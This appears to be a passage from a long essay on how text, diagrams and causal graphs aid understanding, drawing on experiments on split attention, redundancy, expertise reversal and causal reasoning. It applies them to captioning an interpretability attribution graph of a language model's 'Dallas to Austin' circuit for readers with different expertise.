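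One format can also *constrain* how people interpret another by ruling out a misreading. Menendez quotes Ainsworth's example of the phrase "the cat is by the dog", which doesn't specify which side the cat is on. A picture has to put the cat on one side. Having to be specific makes pictures bad at expressing "or", but it is useful here. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes a similar case, in which a caption gives the sea temperature in degrees without naming the scale, and a photograph of a thermometer shows that it is Celsius. With node-link diagrams, the text often constrains the diagram instead. For example, a sentence stating that *say Austin* needs both of its main inputs rules out the reading that either one is enough. This helps only if the reader can tell which arrows the sentence is about.

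Finally, comparing two formats can help a reader *construct* a deeper understanding than either would give alone. For example, a student who compares graphs of a car's distance and speed may realise that the speed is the slope of the distance graph. This use is the hardest for the reader, and Ainsworth calls the evidence for it elusive, because novices often don't benefit as designers intend.

### Children who could not connect two displays

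An experiment with schoolchildren shows that readers can fail to connect two displays even when both are usable. In *Designing and Evaluating Multi-Representational Learning Environments for Primary Mathematics*, Ainsworth (1997) used a computer program to teach pupils aged nine and ten to estimate products such as 21 × 78. After simplifying the numbers, each child predicted how far the estimate would be from the exact answer and entered this prediction on two displays. The program then showed the true distance on both.

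Two of the four displays were pictures. One was an archery target, where each ring stood for another 10% away from the answer, and the other was a wall, where paint landed above or below the middle. The remaining two were mathematical, a percentage with a plus or minus sign and a bar chart with bands of 10%. Ainsworth divided 48 pupils into four groups of 12. One group had both pictures, one had both mathematical displays, one had the target and the percentage, and one did not use the program.

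If a child understood how the two displays were related, the two predictions should agree, even if both were wrong. For example, a child who types 12% should also click on the target's second ring. The table shows how far apart the predictions were and the results of a written test on judging the accuracy of estimates. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Displays | Error in judging accuracy, before and after (out of 8) | Gap between the two predictions, first and second session (out of 4) |
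|---|---|---|
| Two pictures | 3.46, then 2.44 | 0.78, then 0.59 |
| Two mathematical displays | 3.06, then 2.28 | 0.91, then 0.42 |
| One of each | 3.06, then 2.67 | 0.99, then 0.88 |
| No program | 3.26, then 3.58 | none |

All three groups that used the program became better at estimating. But the children with one display of each type did not reliably improve at judging how accurate their estimates were, and their two predictions did not converge.

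The displays themselves were not too hard, since other groups used both successfully. On the percentage display, children who also had the bar chart cut their average error from about 21 percentage points to 12, while those who had the target instead went from about 19 to 18. Ainsworth's explanation is that the two pictures shared the idea of distance from a goal and the two mathematical displays shared numbers, while the target and the percentage shared neither.

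The groups were small, and Ainsworth points out that she did not test the other kinds of mixed pair, such as the wall with the bar chart. Her later experiments with the program gave some children twice as many sessions. In all of these experiments, children whose displays were too hard to coordinate either did not get better at judging accuracy or concentrated on one display. A reader who concentrates on one format may do well, but gets nothing from the other.

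### Split attention

Someone who reads "the inlet valve opens" in a paragraph about a pump has to hold the phrase in mind, find the valve in the drawing, see what it does there, and then find their place in the text again. Psychologists call this *split attention*. According to cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed, matching the text to the drawing uses working memory that the reader needs for understanding the pump.

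Paul Chandler and Sweller published a set of experiments on this in 1991. In one, industrial trainees learned about electrical equipment over three months. Some had conventional instructions, with the text separate from the diagrams, and others had the text built into the diagrams. Neither the text nor the diagrams made sense alone. The trainees with the integrated version did better throughout. When Chandler and Sweller used material that people could understand from one source alone, integrating the text and diagrams did not help.

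*Spatial Contiguity and Spatial Split-Attention Effects in Multimedia Learning Environments* (Cenkci and Schroeder, 2018) pooled 58 comparisons covering 2,426 people and found that placing related words and pictures together improved learning by an average of 0.63 standard deviations. Under the assumptions of the earlier table, the average student with integrated material would outscore about 74% of those with separated material. An earlier meta-analysis by Paul Ginns found a small, statistically unreliable benefit of 0.28 standard deviations for simple material.

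The benefit of integrating text with a diagram is better established than the explanation for it. Schroeder and Cenkci (2020), in *Do Measures of Cognitive Load Explain the Spatial Split-Attention Principle*, reviewed the evidence on whether integrated designs work by reducing cognitive load. *Does presentation size of instructional materials influence the split-attention effect?* (2024) summarises their review as finding that most studies that measured load could not confirm this. It also lists failed replications of the split-attention effect, including three published since 2019. Load is hard to measure. Researchers usually ask learners how much effort they made, and Menendez notes that a low rating could mean that the lesson was easy or that the learner wasn't trying.

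### Redundancy

Text that repeats what a diagram already shows can waste the reader's effort, however well it is placed. Chandler and Sweller used a diagram of blood flowing through the heart, lungs and body, which students could understand on its own. Adding sentences that described the same flow made learning worse, even when the sentences were inside the diagram. Readers presumably can't tell that a sentence is unnecessary until they have read it and checked it against the diagram.

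Pooled evidence mostly concerns a different kind of repetition, in which on-screen text repeats a narrator's words. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 57 studies, Olusola Adesope and John Nesbit found that, overall, people learned more from speech with matching text than from speech alone, but this advantage disappeared when the lesson also had pictures. Showing a few key terms worked better than showing the whole narration. NUS Medicine's *Mayer's 12 Principles of Multimedia Instruction* (2025) includes a similar exception in its version of Mayer's redundancy principle: on-screen text can help a narrated animation if it is short, highlights the key action and sits beside the part it describes.

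Some repetition is necessary, because a reader can't connect two formats that have nothing in common. Repetition can also improve memory, as it did in the lightning experiments in the previous section. A text and a diagram should therefore use the same names, but most of the text's sentences should add something the diagram doesn't show.

### Ways to make the matching easier

Labelled illustrations worked best in Mayer's brake experiments. *Spatial Continuity Effect vs. Spatial Contiguity Failure* (2019) reports two experiments, with 98 and 85 participants, in which the distance between text labels and a picture also affected how much people learned.

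*Matching names and colours.* The evidence for using the same names in a diagram and its text is indirect. Children in the estimation experiment could coordinate two displays that both used numbers, and Ainsworth cites earlier research in which children accepted two representations as equivalent only if they contained the same numbers. Researchers have tested colour more directly. Menendez describes a 2018 study in which colour coding helped eighth-grade chemistry pupils who knew little about the topic, but not those who knew more. *A meta-analysis of Richard Mayer's multimedia learning research* found a medium-sized benefit from cueing, which includes colour, arrows and other ways of directing attention.

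A cue can also direct attention to the wrong place. In an experiment by Canham and Hegarty, people used weather maps to work out wind direction, which depends on air pressure. They were more accurate, and looked more at the relevant details, when pressure stood out on the maps than when temperature did.

Numbering the steps in both the text and the diagram lets a reader go from the third sentence to the third arrow without searching. Jian and Wu's results suggest that people can follow numbered arrows in a drawing, but do not isolate the benefit of putting the same numbers in the text.

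*Text beside the part it describes.* This device has the most evidence behind it, since it is what most split-attention experiments test.

### A caption for the Dallas circuit

Suppose somebody published the Dallas diagram with this caption:

> The city cluster activates the Lone Star features, helped by the region features. The seat-of-government features activate a group that favours a type of answer. The Lone Star features and the answer-type group both raise the probability of the final token, partly through the answer-specific group. The city cluster also activates the answer-specific group directly.

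Every sentence is accurate, but none of the names appear in the diagram. A reader has to match ten phrases to boxes:

| Phrase in the caption | Box in the diagram | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| the city cluster | *Dallas* | Austin is also a city |
| the Lone Star features | *Texas* | the reader may not know the nickname |
| the region features | *state* | Texas is also a region |
| the seat-of-government features | *capital* | *say a capital* fits too |
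| a group that favours a type of answer | *say a capital* | *say Austin* also favours an answer |
| both of these groups | *Texas* and *say a capital* | the last two groups mentioned are *capital* and *say a capital* |
| the final token | *output: Austin* | it could mean the last word of the prompt |
| the answer-specific group | *say Austin* | it could mean the output |
| the first cluster | *Dallas* | the first box on the page is *capital* |
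| that group | *say Austin* | the reader has to look back a sentence |

The reader has to use the diagram to work out whether "the region features" in the caption means *state* or *Texas*. This involves noticing that these features feed the Lone Star ones, finding the box with two inputs from the top row, and working backwards.

The simplest repair is to use the diagram's own names:

> *Dallas*, helped by *state*, activates *Texas*. Separately, *capital* activates *say a capital*. *Texas* and *say a capital* both raise the probability of "Austin", partly through *say Austin*. *Dallas* also acts directly on *say Austin*.

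The reader no longer has to guess what anything refers to, but still has to look back and forth. Nearly all of this caption is also redundant, since the arrows show the same connections. The one thing it adds is that *state* only helps. The earlier paragraph about this circuit had another useful fact, that *say a capital* does not favour any particular city. Both facts can go in the diagram, beside the parts they describe:

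```
   capital           Dallas            state
      |               |  |               :  [supporting role]
      |               |  +-------+.......+
      v               |          v
say a capital         |        Texas
[any capital city]    |        |   |
  |       |           |        |   |
  |       +-----------+--------+   |
  |                   v            |
  |              say Austin        |
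  |           [this city only]     |
  |                   |            |
  +-------------------+------------+
                      v
               output: Austin
```

This version needs no separate caption, so readers don't have to match text to boxes. The experiments behind these changes used brakes, hearts and electrical equipment, and the results might not hold for a node-link diagram of a neural network. The notes fit because there are only seven boxes. In a graph with hundreds of nodes, they would cover the lines, so the text would have to go elsewhere, and readers might need software that links each node to its description.

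## How the reader's prior knowledge changes which format works

The bracketed notes in the last Dallas diagram would help a newcomer, but someone who studies circuits for a living may not need them. In several experiments described so far, including Mayer and Gallini's work on illustrations, readers who knew little gained most from extra help. Psychologists have also found that help designed for novices can stop helping people who know more, or even make them do worse, an effect they call *expertise reversal*.

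### How help becomes a burden

The usual explanation comes from cognitive load theory. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) starts from the idea that people use organised knowledge in long-term memory to decide what to look at and what to do next. Novices lack this knowledge, so with an unfamiliar wiring diagram they can only try things until something works, which uses up most of their working memory. Text that explains the diagram shows them where to look and what to do next.

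An experienced electrician already knows where to look in a diagram. If the diagram comes with text, the electrician has to match each sentence to what they know and settle any differences. Suppose a text on the tyre pump describes the piston as sucking in air. An engineer who thinks of the outside air as pushing in has to work out that both descriptions refer to the same event. This takes effort and teaches the engineer nothing about the pump.

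Kalyuga treats this as similar to the redundancy in Chandler and Sweller's heart experiment, except that here the text repeats what the reader already knows instead of what the diagram shows. A sentence that one reader needs can therefore be redundant for another.

In this research, an "expert" is someone who is fluent in one class of tasks, so even a preschool child could be an expert at folding paper. Trainees can become experts in a few weeks, so psychologists can study the same people before and after training.

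### Trainees before and after practice

In a 1998 study by Kalyuga, Chandler and Sweller, trainees learned from electrical wiring diagrams with or without embedded explanations. At first, the explanations helped a great deal. The advantage shrank after all the trainees had intensive training in the same kind of task. After more training, the trainees who had only the diagram scored higher and rated their material as easier.

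A second study used a *nomogram*, a chart from which a machine operator reads the right number of revolutions per minute for a drill or lathe. Chandler, Kalyuga and Sweller (2000), in *Incorporating learner experience into the design of multimedia instruction*, gave inexperienced trade apprentices the chart with written text, spoken text, both or neither. The apprentices did better with spoken text than with written text, and found the chart hardest to understand without any text.

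*When using sound with a text or picture is not beneficial* (Kalyuga, 2000) compares a narrated chart with a bare one. For a bronze part, learners heard instructions to find the range of cutting speeds for bronze in a table, then choose the diagonal line for the lowest available speed in that range, and so on. The screen highlighted the matching part of the chart at each step. After some training, learners did about equally well with either chart. After more training, they did better with the bare one.

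The table gives each difference from Kalyuga's 2007 review in standard deviations. Positive numbers mean learners did better with the explanation.

| Diagram and test | Novices | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wiring diagram, operating and troubleshooting | 1.67 | −0.44 |
| Wiring diagram, finding faults | 1.89 | −0.88 |
| Nomogram, multiple choice | 1.18 | −0.62 |

The evidence is stronger for novices (first column) than for trained learners (second column). The comparisons involved 17 to 38 people. If the groups were equal in size, the 95% confidence intervals for trained learners are about −1.2 to 0.3, −1.6 to −0.1 and −1.3 to 0.0. Only the second interval, for finding faults, clearly rules out no difference. The lowest plausible value for novices is about 0.4.

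In the last stage of the nomogram study, the learners also could not avoid the explanation, because the commentary started at once and ran for 45 seconds without a break. Printed text might do less harm because readers can skip a paragraph. The bare chart lacked step headings, highlighting and animation as well as commentary, so the study cannot show which of these got in the way of the experienced learners.

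The mechanism's complexity matters too. Kalyuga describes a 2006 study by Lee and colleagues, in which middle-school pupils learned about gases from a computer simulation. Some saw only words and numbers, and others also saw icons, such as a burner for temperature. Pupils who knew little science did better with the icons, by 1.60 standard deviations, and those who knew more did worse, by 1.39. This happened only when the pupils worked with two quantities at a time. When they worked with temperature, pressure and volume together, the icons helped everyone. A knowledgeable reader may therefore still need support with a complicated mechanism.

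### The average across many studies

*One Size Doesn’t Fit All*, a Learning & the Brain article for teachers, describes a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod that pooled 176 effects from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support, by 0.505 standard deviations, while those with a lot did better with less support, by 0.428 standard deviations.

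If scores follow a bell curve, the average novice given more support would outscore about 69% of novices given less. The average knowledgeable learner given less support would outscore about 67% of similar learners given more. The effect for knowledgeable learners is close to what Kalyuga and colleagues found for trained learners, but the effect for novices is less than half the size of the one they found for novices.

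The effect was larger among older students and largest in higher education, though few studies covered primary schools. It was smaller in languages and the humanities than in other subjects. The meta-analysis covers many kinds of support, such as worked examples, so its averages are not specific to text beside a diagram.

The pooled studies also can't show whether cognitive load is the reason experts do better with less help. Learning & the Brain mentions that knowledgeable learners may instead lose motivation when support leaves them little freedom, which would produce the same result.

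### Do diagrams favour experts or novices?

The evidence is mixed on whether diagrams help experts or novices more. Kalyuga's trainees could use a diagram on its own only after practice, Larkin and Simon noted that students need procedures for reasoning from a diagram, and Heiser and Tversky found that the gap between weaker and stronger students was wider after a drawing. These points suggest that diagrams are better for experts, but Mayer found that pictures mainly helped novices.

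The researchers made different comparisons, so their results conflict less than they seem to. Mayer added a drawing to a text, and Kalyuga and colleagues added text to a diagram. In both cases novices gained from the addition, while people who knew more could manage with one format. Neither comparison shows whether a novice who can have only one format should get the diagram or the text.

A 1992 study by Lambiotte and Dansereau, included in Kalyuga's review, compared a diagram and a text more directly. Students listened to a lecture with a *knowledge map* (a node-link diagram of the lecture's ideas), an outline, or a list of terms. The table shows how much better the map and outline groups remembered the central ideas than the list group, again in standard deviations.

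| Aid | Students who knew little | Students who knew more |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge map | 0.61 | −0.85 |
| Outline | 0.29 | −1.05 |

The students who knew more did worse with either the map or the outline than with a plain list, so the drawing itself does not seem to have been the problem. They may already have had their own way of organising the ideas, and the map and the outline each imposed another one. There were only 37 students at each level of knowledge, divided among the three formats, so the apparent advantage of the map over the outline could easily be due to chance.

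Eye-tracking research suggests why experts can manage with a bare diagram. Menendez reports that people with more prior knowledge spend more time looking at the relevant parts of a visualization. They already know what matters, so arrows and highlights only give them more to process. However, some researchers measure prior knowledge by testing people on the topic of the lesson, while others look at which science courses they have taken. Some scholars treat the ability to read diagrams as a separate skill.

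### Knowing the subject and knowing the notation

To read a diagram, a person needs *subject knowledge*, which is familiarity with the thing the diagram explains, and *notation knowledge*, which is knowing what the marks mean and how to use them. A reader can have either kind without the other. For example, a bicycle mechanic knows what an inlet valve does but may never have seen a causal graph.

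The nomogram study was mostly about notation. Learners received commentary on which line to choose and practiced with the same kind of chart in training, so eventually they did not need the commentary.

A 1996 study by McNamara and colleagues compared two versions of a science text, one of which had extra explanations to connect its ideas. According to Kalyuga, readers who knew little about the subject did better with the fuller version. Readers who knew more did better with the sparser version on questions that required problem solving or inference, but better with the fuller version on questions about what the text stated.

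Apparently either kind of knowledge can make an explanation redundant. If so, the text beside a diagram does two separate jobs, and a reader can outgrow one before the other:

| What the reader already knows | What the text should explain |
|---|---|
| Neither the subject nor the notation | What the marks mean and what the parts do |
| The subject only | What the marks mean |
| The notation only | What the parts do |
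| Both | Only facts that the diagram leaves out |

The experiments described here did not test the proposal in this table. Practice with wiring diagrams probably teaches people about both circuits and diagrams, so the 1998 study cannot separate their effects. A better test would teach one group how the devices work, without using diagrams, and teach another to read the diagrams, without explaining the devices. Both groups would then study a new diagram with one kind of text or the other. If the table is right, each kind of text would be redundant only for the group that had already learned what it explains.

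The distinction may also explain why novices often do well with pictorial diagrams, which require little knowledge of notation. innovations-report's *Pre-lecture diagrams help students take better notes, learn more* describes an experiment by Dung Bui and Mark McDaniel in which 144 undergraduates with no mechanical experience listened to an explanation of car brakes. Some had blank paper, some a brief text outline, and some a more detailed overview with diagrams of how the parts fit together. Students who were poor at organising new material into a coherent whole solved problems much better with the diagrams, while the outline hardly helped them. The overview also contained more information than the outline, so the diagrams may not account for all of the improvement.

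### Three readers of the same circuit

None of these experiments used explanations of neural networks, so applying their results to circuit diagrams is an inference. For a circuit diagram, subject knowledge includes both how language models work and what the prompt is about. Most adults in the United States know enough geography to check the Dallas diagram, but not enough biochemistry to check one for a prompt about an obscure enzyme.

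An interpretability researcher, who studies the internal workings of neural networks, would probably do best with the graph and very little prose. Sentences such as "*Texas* activates *say Austin*" repeat an arrow that the researcher can already read. But the researcher has never seen this circuit, so the text should state which features *Texas* combines and how strong the shortcut from *Dallas* is. If the graph has hundreds of nodes, even the researcher may need a summary, just as the pupils who knew more science needed icons when they dealt with three quantities together.

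An engineer from another field is easier to misjudge, because engineers read diagrams all the time. An electrical engineer may assume that the lines in the Dallas diagram work like wires, which stay in place whatever signal passes through them. But the arrows in an attribution graph hold for one prompt only. Kalyuga warns that people tend to rely on familiar knowledge even when it is the wrong knowledge for the task. The engineer therefore needs a short key before anything else:

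> An arrow from A to B means that A contributed to B on this prompt. Each box is a group of features that the researchers chose to merge. A missing arrow does not prove there was no influence.

After that, the engineer could probably follow the diagram with a sentence or two about what features are.

An auditor or official may have neither kind of knowledge and still have to decide whether to rely on the researchers' account. Prose seems the better starting point for this reader because it can explain what a feature is and what the researchers did before the reader sees any arrows. A small diagram with the same names could follow. Business auditors face a similar choice between written and visual descriptions of a company's processes. *The influence of business process representation on performance of different task types* (Ritchi, Jans and colleagues, 2018) cites Carnaghan's 2006 suggestion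 that combining the two might be better than using either alone. An auditor who reviews many circuits will learn the notation, and may then prefer the researcher's version.

One page can't easily serve all three readers. Novices don't have to search for text placed inside the diagram, but experts can't easily ignore it. The same conflict arises with definitions of difficult words. In a 1998 study by Yeung and colleagues, fifth-grade pupils understood a text better with definitions printed directly above the words, while university students understood it better with a glossary at the end. Kalyuga recommends letting experienced learners turn explanations off, which is simple on a screen. But this works only if readers know what they need, and an engineer who has misread the arrows might see no reason to open the key. A designer could keep the key in view for everyone and make only the notes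 about individual boxes optional.

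## Causal graphs as aids to memory, prediction and decisions

An engineer who has read the key to the Dallas diagram still has to use the diagram, for example to remember the chain of causes or predict what a change would do. Many of the experiments described so far tested these abilities with drawings that look like the devices they explain, whereas a circuit diagram has only names and arrows. Psychologists have studied causal graphs that also consist of names and arrows, mostly about health, money and invented systems, and their results are probably a closer guide to what readers can get from a circuit diagram.

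### Remembering a chain of causes

In *The effect of causal diagrams on text learning* (McCrudden, Schraw and colleagues, 2007), people studied a science text about the effects of space travel on the human body. A causal graph summarised the text as five chains leading from the lack of gravity to dangers such as kidney stones. In the first experiment, readers who had the graph beside the text understood the chains better than readers who had only the text, even when both had the same study time. In the second, people who studied only the graph remembered the chains as well as people who studied only the text. The graph did not affect memory for the main ideas in either experiment.

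Verbrugge, Stas and Jaspaert (2017), in *Text, images and diagrams as information providers*, translated the text and graph into Dutch and tested 91 secondary-school pupils with an average age of 17. After studying, the pupils did a short writing task and a test on the main ideas. They then saw the name of a danger, such as kidney stones, and wrote down as many steps leading to it as they could remember.

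| Materials | Study time | Causal steps recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Graph only | 4 minutes | 52% |
| Text and graph | 8 minutes | 39% |
| Text only | 8 minutes | 34% |
| Text and six pictures | 8 minutes | 33% |

The four groups again remembered the main ideas about equally well. They also did about equally well on the easiest chain, which led to muscle loss. The pupils who had only the graph did best on the other four chains.

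These results conflict with the 2007 study in two ways. The graph alone beat the text alone, and adding the graph to the text did not reliably help.

The graph contained only the steps that the test covered, while the 1,171-word text also included secondary information. Verbrugge and colleagues offer this as the most straightforward reason for the graph's advantage, but they can't separate it from any benefit of the arrows. It also doesn't explain why the two groups tied in the study by McCrudden and colleagues, which used the same graph. Those participants were university students, who may have been better than schoolchildren at picking the chains out of a long text. Study time doesn't explain the difference between the two studies, since the schoolchildren had less time with the graph than the university students did.

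The second conflict may have arisen because the pupils who had both formats read the text, decided that they understood it and barely looked at the graph. Verbrugge and colleagues cite earlier research in which students often skipped or skimmed diagrams, and they suggest showing the graph first. They also describe a 2011 study by McCrudden, Magliano and Schraw in which people who studied a causal graph and then read the text recalled more than people who read the text twice.

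The second conflict may also be partly due to chance, because each group had only about 23 pupils. Verbrugge and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0015 for the difference between the graph alone and the graph with text, but the test statistic beside it corresponds to about 0.03. If the groups were equal in size, the same statistic implies that adding the graph to the text could have changed recall by anything from a loss of about 7 percentage points to a gain of about 17. So the experiment doesn't rule out a benefit like the one in the 2007 study.

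This kind of benefit may not require a graph. In *The use of adjunct displays to facilitate comprehension of causal relationships* (2007), three of the researchers from the space-travel study had people read a text and then study a causal graph, study a list or reread the text. Those who studied the graph or the list recalled more of the causal steps than those who reread the text. Much of the gain in memory may therefore come from the writer picking out the steps, which can be done in either format.

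### Tracing every route from cause to effect

Finding every way that one thing can affect another is a different task from remembering a chain. In *Identifying causal pathways with and without diagrams*, Corter, Mason and colleagues (2011) gave 172 people nine causal links among five letters. Each person saw the links as a diagram, a single run of text or a list with one link per line, and had to write down all the ways that H could affect R. There are seven, from the direct link to a route through all the other letters.

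| Format | People | Fully correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram | 60 | 50% | 381 seconds |
| Run of text | 53 | 43% | 510 seconds |
| Column of text | 59 | 24% | 518 seconds |

Nearly everyone (98%) found the direct link, but only 54% found the longest route. The diagram's advantage over text was 2 percentage points on the direct link and 17 on the longest route. This roughly fits Larkin and Simon's argument, because a reader of the list has to search more to build a longer route.

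The diagram was reliably better than the two kinds of text combined, but its 7-point lead over the run of text could easily be due to chance with groups of this size. Two facts suggest that its advantage over an ordinary list would be larger. The text presented the links in an order that let people build every route in one pass, like the Dallas sentences when read from the bottom up, and 27% of the people who had text reported drawing their own diagram.

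A second study, with a new set of ten links, gave a similar result. People who had text got 39% or 42% fully correct, depending on its layout, and people who had a diagram got 52% or 62%. The 62% came from a diagram whose arrows ran from right to left, which took people much longer (621 seconds, against 356 for the usual direction). The difference in accuracy between the two diagrams was not statistically reliable.

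The letters in these studies had no meaning, so people could rely only on the links. Mason (2013) tested the effect of meaningful labels in a doctoral dissertation, *Use of External Representations in Reasoning about Causality*. In the first study, 160 people answered four questions about a six-node graph. Half saw letters, and half saw variables about veterans: time in combat, injury, psychological distress, physical activity, smoking and early death. The arrows were the same in both versions. The table shows the average number of questions that people answered fully correctly, out of four.

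| | Letters | Real-world names |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 1.73 | 1.62 |
| Diagram | 2.64 | 1.54 |

The diagram helped only when the labels were letters. One question exaggerates the drop with real-world names. When asked which variables psychological distress affects, 18 of the 39 people who had the diagram with those names listed the variables that affect distress instead. But the pattern remained when Mason left that question out. Mason had suggested beforehand that familiar names might distract people from the arrows or bring in beliefs that conflict with them. If so, it is puzzling that the names made so little difference to people who had the text.

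In Mason's later studies, people made more errors when a circuit diagram had words in place of arrowheads, and people who had a causal graph or its equivalent in text did not find it easier to reason from causes to effects than from effects to causes. Working back from a symptom is still hard when repairing a pump, because a graph makes it easy to list the possible causes but the mechanic has to find out which of them is responsible.

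### Seeing compared with forcing

A reader who can trace every route may still make a wrong prediction by confusing what a part's state *indicates* with what that state *does*. Suppose that a nearby storm (Z) makes a barometer read low (X) and also brings rain (Y). The barometer has no effect on the rain. In a rather stormy place, with invented numbers:

- A storm is nearby on half of all days, so P(Z) = 0.5.
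- The barometer reads low with probability 0.8 if there is a storm and 0.2 if there isn't.
- It rains with probability 0.9 if there is a storm and 0.1 if there isn't.

Somebody who *sees* a low reading should expect rain. Over 1,000 days, there are 500 with a storm, and the barometer reads low on 400 of them. It also reads low on 100 of the 500 days without a storm. So 400 of the 500 low readings, or 80%, happen when a storm is nearby. The probability of rain on a day with a low reading is therefore

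$$P(Y \mid X) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.74$$

Now suppose that somebody *forces* the reading by opening the barometer and jamming the needle at "low". The reading no longer carries any information about storms, so the probability of a storm goes back to 0.5. Using Judea Pearl's notation, in which *do*(X) means that someone sets X from outside:

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.1 = 0.5$$

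The chance of rain on any day is also 0.5, so jamming the needle does not change the weather. The two calculations use the same probabilities of rain and differ only in the probability of a storm.

On a causal graph, forcing X means deleting every arrow into X and leaving the rest alone:

```
  Seeing a low reading            Forcing a low reading

       Z (storm)                       Z (storm)
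       /      \                               \
      v        v                               v
 X (reads    Y (rain)            X (jammed   Y (rain)
   low)                            low)
```

In the left-hand graph, X and Y are linked through Z, so observing X provides evidence about Y. In the right-hand graph, nothing links them. A reader can see this without arithmetic.

The numbers alone would not have been enough to work this out. If the arrows ran from X to Z and from Z to Y, so that the reading caused the storm, the graph could, with suitable probabilities, produce exactly the same pattern of readings, storms and rain over the 1,000 days. But forcing a low reading would then raise the chance of rain to 0.74. Readers can reject this second graph because they already know that barometers don't cause storms. They have no such knowledge about two unfamiliar features in a neural network,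 so they need arrows to show which one affects the other.

The same rule applies to the Dallas circuit. If researchers switch off *Texas*, they override its inputs, so the reader should delete the arrows into it from *Dallas* and *state*. *Dallas* is still active, and its shortcut to *say Austin* is still there. Merely seeing that *Texas* is inactive on some other prompt is different. It probably means that the prompt doesn't mention Dallas, in which case the shortcut is inactive too. Someone who confuses these two situations will expect switching off *Texas* to have too large an effect. (Even with the right arrows deleted, the reader needs to know how the remaining inputs combine, which a plain arrow doesn't show.)

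Kleinberg and Marsh (2020) note in *Tell me something I don't know* that several experiments suggest people can learn causal models and use them to choose actions. A graph can help with this. Corter and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Easterday and colleagues asked students questions about policy options. Students who received a diagram did best on the immediate task, while those who had to construct one did better when they later applied what they had learned.

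### Decisions about familiar topics

Most of this research used invented systems, so the participants had no prior beliefs about the subject. *How causal information affects decisions* (Zheng, Marsh, Nickerson and Kleinberg, 2020) compared invented topics with familiar ones. According to Kleinberg and Marsh's summary of the study, people who received causal information that followed established guidelines made worse choices about everyday matters, such as managing their weight, than people who did not. The same people used the same type of information successfully when the topic was new to them.

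Kleinberg and Marsh then tested whether people would use a causal graph better if they first noticed the gaps in their knowledge. Each participant answered five multiple-choice questions about preventing or managing type 2 diabetes. Half saw a graph with each question. The graphs had at most six factors, with plus and minus signs on the arrows, and contained information that could help answer the questions.

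In the first experiment, some people explained in detail how diabetes develops and how treatment controls it, while others only listed characteristics of the disease. In the second, some people first took a quiz of 24 true/false statements about diabetes. The table covers only people without diabetes.

| What people did first | Correct without graph | Correct with graph |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: listed characteristics | 74.8% | 60.1% |
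| Experiment 1: explained the causes | 71.2% | 70.6% |
| Experiment 2: nothing | 72.1% | 58.6% |
| Experiment 2: took the quiz | 72.7% | 71.8% |

Without the explanation or quiz, people did about 14 percentage points worse with the graph in both experiments. With the explanation or quiz, the graph neither hurt nor helped. People who had the graph generally spent longer on the questions, so they weren't simply ignoring it.

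It is less clear why the explanation and the quiz worked. Kleinberg and Marsh suggest people may have used the graph to fill gaps they had just noticed, or may have decided they could manage without it. Quiz scores were unrelated to decision accuracy, so knowing more about diabetes did not seem to be the reason. The first experiment also included people with diabetes, and neither the graph nor the explanation reliably changed their answers. Kleinberg and Marsh think personal experience may make beliefs harder to revise.

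These experiments did not include a text, so the harm might have come from the arrows and boxes. Kleinberg, Leone and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Causal information changes how we reason* by writing a text to match the content of each graph. They asked 337 people four questions about health and money, each with a graph, the matching text or nothing extra. In one question, Robert's mother has type 2 diabetes and his doctor has told him that he is at risk too. He has stopped eating fast food, but his blood pressure is still high. The options are to spend less time with his mother, do nothing, take blood pressure medication, or walk instead of driving twice a month. The right answer is the medication, because high blood pressure increases his risk.

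| Information | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 61.6% |
| Text | 53.5% |
| Causal graph | 50.1% |

Both formats made people reliably worse, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The harm therefore seems to come from giving people causal information about a familiar topic rather than from drawing it as a diagram. Two of the four questions covered topics where the 2020 study had already found this harm, so the size of the drop may not be typical of everyday decisions.

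When participants explained their reasoning, many cited their own preferences or guesses about what would be easy to do. One person chose exercise because they felt "we're overmedicating people". Two others considered how hard it is to keep to a healthy diet and came to opposite conclusions. Among people given no extra information, those who mentioned their prior knowledge or experience tended to do better, but among those given a graph, mentioning these things did not predict a better answer.

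Kleinberg and colleagues think that people struggle most when the information agrees with only some of their beliefs, because they have to reconcile the two. The evidence is mixed. With the text, a partial match predicted more mistakes. With the graph, the only predictor of accuracy in this analysis was relying entirely on the information provided. The study was exploratory and did not measure what people actually knew, so these patterns need testing in new data.

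The Dallas circuit is a familiar topic in this sense. Most readers in the United States have firm beliefs about how to reason from Dallas to Austin, but a language model need not work the same way. A reader asked what would happen if California features replaced the Texas ones could answer "Sacramento" from geography without looking at the graph, so that answer would show little about whether the graph had helped. The shortcut from *Dallas* to *say Austin* is a more revealing case, since it has no obvious counterpart in the two steps a person would take. Readers may overlook that arrow because they have already decided how the model must reach its answer.

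Asking readers to write down how they think the model finds its answer before they see the graph might help them notice such differences. The diabetes experiments make this plausible, but they did not involve explanations of AI systems, and participants answered questions about what a person should do, whereas questions about a circuit are about what the model will do.

### How much of the graph to show

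The harm on familiar topics may depend on how much the graph contains. Kleinberg and colleagues summarise experiments from 2023 about choices such as buying a house. Narrowly targeted causal information improved people's decisions, but adding extra information made them worse. Highlighting the relevant paths in a larger graph worked about as well as showing those paths alone, which suggests people had trouble telling which parts of a graph mattered for the question.

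That difficulty could reconcile these results with the experiments on tracing routes. Corter and colleagues asked how H could affect R, so readers knew exactly where on the diagram to start and stop. The start and end are less clear in the question about Robert. Before following any arrow, the reader has to match "take medication for his blood pressure" and "reduce his risk" to nodes on the graph and rule out the other options. In Larkin and Simon's terms, a diagram makes searching easy once the reader has found the right place, but the reader has to find that place first.

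Comparing a graph of only the relevant paths with a full graph is a little unfair, because someone who already knew the answer has picked out the paths for the reader. The space-travel graph had a similar advantage over the text, since it contained exactly what the test asked for. But a published circuit usually has to serve readers whose questions its authors can't foresee.

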